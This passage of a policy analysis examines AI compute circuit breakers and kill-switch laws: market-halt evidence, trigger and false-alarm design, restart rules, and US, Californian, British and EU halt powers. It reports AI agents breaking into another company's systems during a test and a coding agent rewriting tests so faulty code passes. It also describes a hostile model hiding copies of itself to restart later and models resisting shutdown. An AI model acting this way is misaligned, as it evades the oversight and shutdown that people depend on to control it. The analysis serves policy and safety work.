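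China's circuit breaker fared much worse. Introduced in January 2016, it paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It halted trading on two of its first four days, 4 and 7 January, and the authorities quickly abolished it, as MIT Sloan recounts. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues) also reports that it failed. It probably failed partly because the two thresholds were so close together. Once the first halt ended, anyone who wanted to sell knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them selling until the next day.

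### The magnet effect

An investor who can't sell during a halt may prefer to sell just before it. If many investors do so, the price falls faster, the halt becomes more likely, and more investors hurry to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in a theoretical model that traders may bring their trades forward in this way, making price movements larger. The paper also modelled a halt covering two markets for the same asset, and found that traders moved from the main market to the smaller one, which became more volatile.

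*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a more detailed model. As prices approach the threshold, volatility rises sharply, trading increases, and large falls become more likely than large rises. The paper's analysis of market data supports these predictions. It also finds that a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on the circumstances. A 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang had already found that a breaker tends to lower share prices and make them more likely to reach the threshold. Hui Chen, one of the researchers, has questioned whether it was necessary to halt the market so often in March 2020, when the bad news was real.

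Evidence from actual markets on whether circuit breakers work is mixed, partly because they trip so rarely. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that researchers have therefore turned to models, and that in most models, halts make markets less efficient. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes breakers as "ill-understood and understudied". AI researchers who cite market breakers are therefore borrowing a mechanism whose effectiveness finance researchers have not settled.

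One possible remedy is to base the trigger on volatility instead of price, which reduces the side effects, according to *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*. Another is to leave halts to an official's discretion. Theorists have suggested that this should cause less selling in advance, because traders can't tell exactly when a halt will come. American markets have both discretionary powers and automatic rules, as Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020) sets out.

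### Who has applied the comparison to AI

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, takes the comparison furthest. He separates accidental loss of control from adversarial loss of control. In the accidental kind, AI systems interact faster than people can follow, much as in a flash crash, and the danger mostly ends when someone disconnects them. He recommends automatic breakers that people can reset quickly. In the adversarial kind, a model is working against attempts to stop it. He recommends measures that officials authorise step by step and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. (The stock-market rule he cites, Rule 80B, is no longer operative. The current one is Rule 7.12.)

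Gruetzemacher thinks breakers could be introduced now without much political difficulty, because markets, power grids and nuclear plants already use similar devices. He insists that a breaker should disconnect the AI system if the breaker itself fails. But his framework excludes detection and verification, which are the hardest part of choosing a trigger. When an alarm goes off, people may not know whether the cause is accidental or adversarial. The agents at OpenAI, for example, were trying to get a high score on a test, which looks like an accident of training, but they broke into computers to do it.

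*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents trade services with each other. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of resources. The response would start with higher fees or limits on how often particular agents can act, and could extend to a pause in all non-essential activity. The paper does not suggest values for the thresholds.

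*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes similar tiered breakers, along with compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. A delay gives people time to react even if no alarm has gone off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* considers putting breakers on the stock market, the power grid and supply chains. These would limit the damage by keeping an AI failure from spreading through those systems, but they would not stop the AI.

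*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested AI traders in a simulated market with a rule that sold their shares after a 3% loss. The rule caused the price to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed other traders past their own limits. Unlike a trading halt, which freezes activity, this rule made each agent act. The equivalent risk for data centres would be a halt at one site that automatically moves its work to another, where it might set off another alarm.

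*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that monitoring cannot limit the probability of a harm that is irreversible as soon as it happens. In its simulations, the chance of catastrophe stayed the same however many monitors there were and whatever threshold they used, because the model assumes that catastrophes arrive at random times that monitoring cannot affect. Real emergencies often give some warning, as the one at OpenAI did for weeks, but the argument still holds for harms that give none. For those, the paper recommends removing the exposure beforehand, for example by never giving a coding agent the power to delete a company's live database.

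### Why AI has no S&P 500

The S&P 500 makes a good trigger because everyone can see the same number. It comes from public trades, updates throughout the day, and is hard for any single company to move. It also measures what regulators are worried about, a rapid fall in prices. Exchanges have changed the threshold several times, but they have not had to argue about whether the market had fallen that far.

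No comparable number exists for AI. FLOP measures the size of a computation, and a large computation may be harmless. Scores on tests of dangerous capabilities depend on the test and on how hard the tester tries. The company that would have to stop work holds most of the evidence of an incident. Deaths and financial losses are easier to count, but only after the harm has occurred. The triggers in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would include 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" when a shutdown would be justified.

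Because AI development has no shared number like the S&P 500, which investors can all see and none can hide, a developer can often influence whether a trigger seems to have been met. A developer that expects a bad test result to stop its work has an incentive to run fewer tests, classify an incident as an ordinary software fault, or make its detectors less sensitive. This parallel with the magnet effect is an inference that none of the researchers above appears to draw, but it fits what is known about self-reporting in general.

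A simple calculation shows what honest reporting requires. Suppose that reporting an incident leads to a halt costing the developer c, and that hiding it leads to a penalty P if someone finds out, which happens with probability q. A developer that cares only about money will report when

c < q × P

If outsiders discover one hidden incident in five, the penalty has to be more than five times the cost of the halt. A penalty of that size is easy to impose if the halt lasts a day and very hard if it lasts a month. Whistleblower programmes and outside evaluators help by making discovery more likely.

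The magnet effect would be strongest if one developer's incident halted the whole industry. Other developers that saw the halt coming would have a reason to start large training runs early or copy their models to places the halt didn't cover. Halting only the developer that had the incident avoids this, but it gives that developer more reason to hide the incident, because it would fall behind its competitors during the halt. A tiered breaker would have to deal with both problems.

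Keeping parts of the trigger secret could also help. Tomašev and colleagues would withhold monitoring details from the agents so that they couldn't plan around them. A government could do the same with developers to a limited extent, publishing the kinds of event that lead to a halt but keeping the exact settings of its detectors confidential. Developers would object to a halt under a rule they can't read, and they'd have a good case if the halt were long, but a much weaker one if it were short.

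### Choosing a trigger

Four kinds of observation seem most useful as triggers for an AI compute circuit breaker. The comparison in this table is inferred from the market evidence and the verification methods already described.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness | Reasonable first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident, such as agents breaking into another company's systems | Hard to dismiss | May come after serious harm; the developer may not report it | Automatic pause of the workload involved |
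| A capability result, such as a model passing a test of dangerous skills | Can come before any harm | Testers can avoid the test or run it badly; a capable model may do no harm | Human decision, since hours rarely matter |
| An unexplained workload, such as a power pattern that doesn't match the declared work | Doesn't depend on the developer's honesty | Many false alarms; sensors not yet proven at scale | Automatic pause, then a re-run of the work |
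| Lost monitoring, such as a dead camera or broken seal | Gives the operator a reason to keep monitoring working | Equipment also fails by accident | Short repair period, then an automatic pause |

Loss of monitoring is the most attractive of these triggers for an international agreement. It requires no judgement about how dangerous a model is, and both sides can check whether a camera is working. It also gives operators a reason not to hide anything from the monitors, because doing so would cause a halt instead of avoiding one. The repair period should be shorter for larger clusters. A week would be far too long for 100,000 H100s but harmless for 1,000.

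Capability results differ from the other three because they normally concern a model that is still under its developer's control. Debating the result for a few days may do little damage, provided the developer doesn't deploy the model in the meantime. Automatic halts make more sense for incidents and unexplained workloads, which may get worse every minute.

Speed is the main argument for automation. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* measured a delay of more than four minutes before one system of AI traders reached a decision, and a committee of officials would take far longer. Tomašev and colleagues think that automated overseers may need permission to interrupt agents because people would be too slow. The argument against automation is that machines can react to false information. In 2013 hackers posted a false report from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and automated trading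 wiped out $136 billion of market value within minutes. An attacker could similarly try to stop a rival's training run by faking an alarm. A breaker should therefore require two independent signals, or respond to a single signal with a measure that causes little disruption.

### How many alarms would be real?

Real emergencies should be rare, so even a good detector would mostly produce false alarms. Take an invented example in which a real emergency happens on one day in 1,000. The detector catches 95% of real emergencies and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. If b is the share of days with an emergency, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

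(b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

With these numbers, the probability that an alarm is real is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), or about 9%. Over 1,000 days, the detector would raise about ten false alarms and one real one.

Even perfect detection would barely change this probability, leaving it at about 9%. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of days would raise it to 49%. The false-alarm rate therefore matters more for a circuit breaker than the detection rate, which developers usually emphasise. Current sensors still raise too many false alarms. Kimpson's detector raised them much more often than once in 100 days, even on a single chip.

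The number of false alarms also grows with the number of sites. If 1,335 data centres each had a detector with a 1% daily false-alarm rate, they would produce about 13 false alarms worldwide every day. It would therefore be unreasonable to halt every site because of an alarm at one.

These odds may help explain why people ignore alarms. Staff who dismiss an alarm that has a 9% chance of being real will be right ten times out of eleven, and each false alarm makes them more likely to dismiss the next alarm. A rule that stops the workload automatically removes that choice, but staff may try to disable the rule if the stops are too disruptive.

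### A short first halt and a confirmed second one

If every alarm in the example led to a 30-day halt, the facility would be off about a quarter of the time, since alarms would come about once every 91 days of operation. Nearly all of that downtime would be unnecessary. No company would accept that, and few governments would impose it.

Now suppose each alarm halts the facility for one day while someone runs a second check, and only a confirmed alarm leads to a 30-day halt. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, the probability that an alarm is real rises from 9% to 90% once the second check confirms it. A needless 30-day halt would then happen about once in 27 years, and false alarms would take up a little over 1% of the facility's operating time.

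This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two checks are independent. If the second check repeated half of the first check's false alarms, the probability would rise only to about 15%. This could easily happen if both checks used the same power sensors, so the second should use different evidence, such as network records, a re-run of the work, or an on-site inspection. Requiring confirmation also raises the share of real emergencies missed from 5% to about 10%, because the second check will sometimes clear a real one.

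A 9% chance of catastrophe can justify a long halt if the catastrophe is large enough. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, a halt is justified when the harm it would prevent is more than 1/p times the losses it causes. At 9% that is about 11 times, which a true catastrophe would easily exceed. But a one-day halt would prevent most of the harm during that day, and people can extend it once they know more. Only an emergency that a one-day halt can't contain, such as a model that has already copied itself elsewhere, would call for a wide and lengthy response at the first alarm.

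Gruetzemacher reaches a similar conclusion about the most severe measures. He doubts that automatic breakers are suitable for shutting down power grids or other critical infrastructure, because a false alarm would itself be a disaster. He would reserve such a shutdown for threats that officials have verified with very high confidence, but he allows an exception if people have lost the ability to act at all.

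The steps from the first halt to the last should be far enough apart to give people time to think. China's thresholds were too close together for that. The halts might sensibly cover one workload first, then every workload using the same model, then all of a developer's large clusters, and finally other developers. Gruetzemacher expects the jump from one data centre to many to be abrupt, because an incident that spreads beyond one site has probably spread widely. The American rule that each of the first two halts can happen only once a day is also worth copying, so that a second unexplained alarm leads to the next step rather than a repeat of the first.

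Pausing disrupts some workloads less than others. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a run can continue from the last copy after a day's pause. Internal tests can usually wait too. Stopping inference is more disruptive because customers depend on it. The first halt could therefore apply broadly to training and testing but only slow or restrict inference, unless inference caused the alarm.

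### When to switch back on

A stock-market halt ends when the time is up, whether or not anyone understands what happened. A fixed time limit makes sense for a panic, because traders may calm down or find new information in 15 minutes. It makes much less sense for AI, because a faulty model will still be faulty after the pause. Even in markets, a pause does nothing about bad news that turns out to be true, as investors found in March 2020.

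Gruetzemacher warns that lifting a halt before dealing with its cause puts everyone back in the situation that prompted it. OpenAI's restart in July is an example. Tomašev and colleagues would let full operation resume only after someone has classified the anomaly. They also want a safe way to restart when a halt proves unwarranted, which matters a great deal if most halts are unwarranted.

So the first halt should end when the operator can explain the alarm. If the operator has no explanation by the deadline, the halt should continue and the case should go to whoever decides on the second step. If the halt instead expired unless someone objected, an operator would benefit from stalling, because the operator usually holds most of the evidence. Others also have to be able to test the explanation. For example, an operator who blames a faulty sensor should be able to replace it and show that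 the reading goes away.

Restarting after a longer halt needs stricter conditions. The operator should identify the cause, fix it, and repeat the test or workload under observation to confirm that the problem doesn't return. Someone outside the team responsible should agree before the restart. Logs and saved copies of the model have to survive the halt, because an operator with something to hide would have a day or more to delete them. Gruetzemacher suggests first starting up in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. That could mean using fewer chips, with no outside connection and more monitoring. Safe mode would also catch some of the real emergencies that the second check wrongly cleared.

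He describes one way even this could fail. A hostile model could hide copies of itself on ordinary devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and starts the model again when the authorities relax. This would take careful planning and passwords for many devices, and nobody has seen anything like it. But the possibility is a reason to restart in stages without announcing the timetable.

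Some halts may never meet their conditions, because no one can find the cause or because the necessary science doesn't exist. A commentary published by the National University of Singapore makes this criticism of a pause that Anthropic has discussed, and calls a pause without exit criteria "merely a deferral". The criticism is fair for a pause lasting years, but it applies less to an emergency halt, since a short deferral can be useful while investigators work. For a long halt, the rule should at least set a date on which someone must either renew the halt with reasons or let it end. Otherwise, developers will expect every halt to become permanent and will resist the first one.

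### Readiness

Stock markets halt trading automatically when publicly known triggers are met. AI companies can stop their own workloads, but governments and companies have not agreed on what should trigger a halt or on the conditions for restarting.

Within months, companies could write and rehearse their own rules for what triggers a halt, how long the first halt lasts and when work can restart. They could also start recording how often their detectors raise false alarms, which nobody can estimate well without that record. Rules that halt computing when monitoring is lost could be introduced first wherever inspectors already have cameras and seals. Triggers based on unexplained workloads would take years, because they depend on sensors that have not been tested in large data centres. Triggers acceptable to rival states would probably take at least as long.

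The United States introduced its market-wide breakers after the crash of 1987 and its single-stock limits after the flash crash of 2010.

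## Who may order a halt, and under what law

A company can stop its own model at any time, but as of December 2026 no American official has a legal power written specifically to make it stop if it refuses. The closest existing power belongs to the European Commission, which can make a company withdraw a model from the EU market. Proposals in Washington, Sacramento and London would go further.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

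The most detailed proposal is H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would let the US secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The secretary would act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of compute at American cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million hours, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to third parties through a hosted or similar service, and together with its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial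 use are exempt.

Both figures could let dangerous systems through. Computation tends to get cheaper, so $100 million will buy more FLOP each year, while better algorithms reduce the FLOP that a dangerous model needs. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, and a new model has none, so on a literal reading the bill would not apply to it until the January after its release. A court might instead count revenue from all of a company's large systems.

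The secretary could close these gaps, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Each time, the department must consider the burden on small businesses, the system's capabilities, and how the company makes the model weights available. It could also use these updates to extend the law to companies that Congress did not have in mind.

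### What counts as an incident

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
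- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include altering its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The 10 deaths and $100 million that press reports emphasise therefore apply to only one of the four. The other three require no harm, so the government could act on a warning sign. But the bill defines loss of control very broadly. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes is pursuing an unintended goal, and the bill, read literally, would require the company to report this to the government. An order has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out a shutdown over a rewritten test, but the department could still receive many trivial reports.

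### From the order to the appeal

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Within 90 days of enactment, the department requires covered companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. It has to consider also requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, reducing its compute, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.
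2. A company reports a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
3. The secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred, and issues an order.
4. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model weights and operating records, notifies operators and users as far as it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
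5. The department checks this through an audit, remote data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. It also sends Congress a report on the incident and the order.
6. The company has 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal.
7. The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order if it files within 60 days.

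The best feature of this procedure is that it requires the government to verify that a halt has happened. A company's own confirmation may be wrong even if it is honest. In July 2026, OpenAI found a version of its model still running six days after the company received reports of a complete shutdown.

The bill gives the department no clear authority to stop a training run. None of the shutdown abilities it lists mentions training, and its definition of a covered system refers to one that a company has already developed, though the department could try to count an unfinished model as covered. The bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting, so a halt would last until the secretary withdrew it or a court overturned it.

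Fines could reach $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system takes in over $20 million a day, so paying the fine could be cheaper than obeying. The department can also ask the attorney general to sue, and defying a court is much riskier than paying a fine.

Fines matter more when a company hides an incident. A company that conceals one for a year can be fined up to about $700 million, or $2 million for each of the 350 days after the 15-day deadline. If outsiders discover one hidden incident in five, the expected fine is $140 million, which the company above earns in a week. A company that cares only about money would therefore hide any incident that it expects to cause a halt of more than a week.

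### Would the bill have applied to the Hugging Face incident?

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover the incident that made it famous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, using an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast interprets it as covering only systems that companies offer to third parties.

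An unreleased model may still be covered. A company must offer a system to third parties to count as a covered company, but whether a system is covered depends only on the cost of its compute. OpenAI sells access to other large models, so the department could argue that it is a covered company and that its unreleased models are covered systems.

The testing exclusion is a bigger obstacle. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that activity on Hugging Face's servers, outside OpenAI's environment, was not part of the test. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that its agents were taking a test throughout. Congress could settle this by excluding only tests that stay within their controlled environment.

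Even if the bill had applied, it would probably have worked too slowly. If OpenAI had treated the alert of 27 June as a covered incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack. The staff on call had decided that the run could continue, so they might well not have reported the alert at all.

The bill's orders also go to companies that operate AI systems, not to data centres. A cloud provider that sells access to a large model might be covered, but one that only rents chips to the developer would not be, so the secretary could not order it to disconnect the chips if the developer refused to stop. An order to the developer would also be useless if the developer had lost control of the system, or if the model were running on someone else's computers. The bill does not cover anyone who runs a downloaded copy and earns less than $500 million from it.

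### Senator Kennedy's bill

Republican Senator John Kennedy has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. Companies would decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked the request.

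Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing such a broad requirement, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. He suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action further.

Leaving the decision with companies avoids the risk of a government misusing the switch. But it would have made little difference in July, when OpenAI could already stop its agents and its staff chose to let them continue.

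### California's order and the November report

California has come closer to an emergency power that the state itself could use. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, directed the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to AI safety law by 16 November, including a kill switch for frontier models that independent organisations would test continually. The order itself does not authorise any shutdown.

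In 2024, Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required a kill switch. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes that law as a compromise that requires transparency rather than giving the state control. Companies have to report only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, so they may not have to report attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

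The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends a power to order an immediate halt. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans will lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order when the danger has passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

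The developer would remain responsible for the first response. According to Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not act. Developers would also have to prepare procedures with their cloud providers for shutting down training runs, autonomous agents and users' access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. According to the report, models already running on independent servers would still be hard to disable.

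These proposals fix several weaknesses of the federal bill. They cover training, let officials act before an incident, and specify when an order should end. They would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. Under the 48-hour deadline, a report on the 27 June alert would have been due on 29 June, twelve days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

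The testers do not exist yet, and Newsom's order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving independent verification organisations. Their independence is also in question. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a METR staff member who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them.

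None of this is binding until the legislature passes it, and legislators can propose new bills when they return on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he intends to work with them on it. Congress could still limit its effect by passing another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California would then have the power to order halts but much less of the information it needs to use that power well. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, outlined a version in November that would keep stricter state laws, but she had not published its text when Broadband Breakfast reported on it.

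### The British amendment on data centres

In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a British Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life, according to TechRound, which relies on reporting by Computer Weekly. Eleven MPs and the campaign group ControlAI backed the amendment. The government had not approved it when TechRound reported.

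Data centre operators would have to take part in emergency exercises and install equipment that lets them obey a shutdown order. They would receive notice where possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court. After an incident, they would need monitoring and mitigation measures in place before resuming work.

An order to a data centre can stop any workload in the building, including training runs and models whose developers are abroad, even if the developer refuses to cooperate. But one building may serve many customers, so ministers could take a hospital's records offline while stopping another customer's model. A good law would probably allow orders to both developers and data centres, normally starting with the developer.

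Exercises may be the most useful part of the amendment. A company that rehearses a shutdown finds out in advance which services fail and which copies it forgot. The American bill requires companies to be able to carry out a shutdown, but not to rehearse one.

### Powers that already exist

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives the Commission powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. By the earlier estimate, $100 million buys about six times that much computation, so the Act's strictest rules reach smaller models than H.R. 9917 would.

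The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can require the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

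For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the European fine would be capped at $600 million, so the company would have less reason to give in to the Commission as a dispute dragged on. The American fine for violating an emergency order would reach that amount after 30 days.

These powers resemble a product recall more than an emergency brake. The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Act does not require a company to stop within a set number of hours. A developer could still run a model elsewhere after it was withdrawn from the European market. The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a model's release, so the Commission would struggle to act on an incident inside a company's test environment.

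Some older emergency laws might cover AI. The US Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war, but it is doubtful whether that includes an AI data centre. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency, which Parliament must approve within seven days. Neither law requires anyone to build a way to shut down a model, and a government that relied on either would have to argue about its authority during the emergency.

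The Trump administration has relied on voluntary cooperation. An order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The order gives the government no power to halt a model. The administration has also written a framework for frontier AI. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the administration had not published this framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If companies treat such a framework as a condition for releasing a model, the government gains some control over releases without any public rules or right of appeal.

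| Law or proposal | Who can order a halt | Grounds | How a company can challenge it | When the halt ends | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Secretary of homeland security | A covered incident has occurred | Petition to the secretary; federal appeals court | Not specified | In committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | Only the company itself | The company's own judgement | Not needed | The company decides | Blocked on 16 September 2026 |
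| California report | State officials | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of loss of control | Court, which can suspend the order | When the danger has passed | Recommendation |
| British amendment | Ministers | Catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or life | High Court | When monitoring and mitigation are in place | Proposal by backbench MPs |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, as a market withdrawal | Serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | Court of Justice | Not specified | Law |

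### Could a government misuse the power?

A government could use a halt order to punish a company it dislikes, or to silence a widely used source of information at a convenient moment. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls a mandatory kill switch "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he also raises concerns about free speech. The article compares the AI Kill Switch Act to a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because of similar worries.

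H.R. 9917 gives these critics some support. Its definition of loss of control is so broad that a hostile secretary could probably find a covered incident at any large AI company. The secretary has to consult two other officials but does not need their agreement, and all three serve the same president. The company's petition goes back to the person who issued the order, and unless a court steps in, a model could be off for a week before that person answers. Under the bill, freedom of information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for the public to judge whether an order was justified.

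In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI in any case, because the security risks are real. He worries that trusting governments unquestioningly would leave the technology with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He proposes looking for security measures that also distribute some of the power.

Lieu argues that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. A good argument for this is that a president who believed a catastrophe was under way would probably act with or without a suitable law. A specific statute at least limits which companies can receive an order and requires proportionate measures and a report to Congress. But most of the bill's safeguards take effect only after the model is off, and the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision or the report.

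A better safeguard would make every order expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it. The government could still act immediately, but it would have to show its evidence to someone outside the administration before extending a halt. H.R. 9917 has no such rule. California's proposal comes closer because it requires an order to be withdrawn when the danger passes, but the state itself would decide when that had happened.

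A government can also fail to order a halt when one is needed. President Trump has called proposals to slow AI development a "conspiracy", and his homeland security secretary might never issue an order, however clear the evidence. An independent body with the right to demand a public decision would help, but none of the American proposals would create one. The bill also would not cover systems that the government builds and runs for itself, because it applies only to companies that sell AI services.

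### Vague triggers, false security and dependent services

Frazier and Klaassen complain that it is unclear who would trigger an AI kill switch, what it would turn off, and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 settles the first two points reasonably well. The secretary decides, and the order applies to a particular company's system. But the bill's list of incidents that justify a shutdown is too broad. California's test of imminent catastrophe is narrower, but it requires officials to predict an event that may have no precedent, using evidence that mostly belongs to the company.

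Thierer's other main worry is that a legal standard would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the minimum and then stopping. Nik Kairinos, the head of the AI company RAIDS AI, argues in TechRound that by the time someone has to switch a system off entirely, people have already missed the warning signs, so continuous monitoring should come first. The July incident supports him on the missed warnings, but it also shows that monitoring fails if nobody has to act on an alert, which is a reason to have both monitoring and an off switch. The false baseline is a real danger if a company only has to certify that its switch works. Regular outside tests, as California proposes, would make that much less likely.

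Thierer also doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack. He is surely right about an attack that lasts minutes, where only an automatic breaker would help. But OpenAI had almost two weeks between its June alert and the attack, and the government could have used that time if it had known about the alert.

*Reason* also reports concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", but the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI told the public about the attack. Thierer's comparison with drones is also weak. He says American rules held drones back while China came to dominate the market. Those rules made companies wait for approval before operating, whereas a shutdown power burdens a company fairly little until the government uses it. Uncertainty about when that might happen is still a burden, especially for businesses that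 depend on the model.

Shutting down a widely used model could interrupt hospitals, banks and other services built on it. H.R. 9917 deals with this mainly in advance, by requiring the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving services to a backup or an earlier version when it writes its rules. The emergency section does not repeat this duty, though an order that needlessly shut down a hospital's software would hardly be proportionate. Users would hear about the order only after the secretary had issued it. Supporters reply that businesses will trust AI agents more if they know someone can contain a failure. PrimeTel's *Lawmakers propose federal AI kill switch* attributes this view to unnamed industry analysts, so it is little more than a plausible guess.

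The most practical protection would be to require hospitals, banks and similar users to keep a fallback that works without the model. They need one anyway, since a model can fail for ordinary reasons. A fallback would also make officials less reluctant to order a halt.

### Can the American bill pass?

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. After that date the bill lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

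The next Congress looks more favourable. House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, because several Republicans, including Kennedy, want action. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

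Wiblin, who supports stronger AI regulation, sees signs that kill switches could attract majorities of that size, but he is less sure of this than about measures against the theft of model weights. Supporters could also attach the bill to must-pass legislation, as congressional leaders are doing with the Chip Security Act. Support for the idea of a kill switch may be wider than support for any particular version, since Kennedy and Lieu both want one but disagree on whether the government should be able to use it.

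### Readiness

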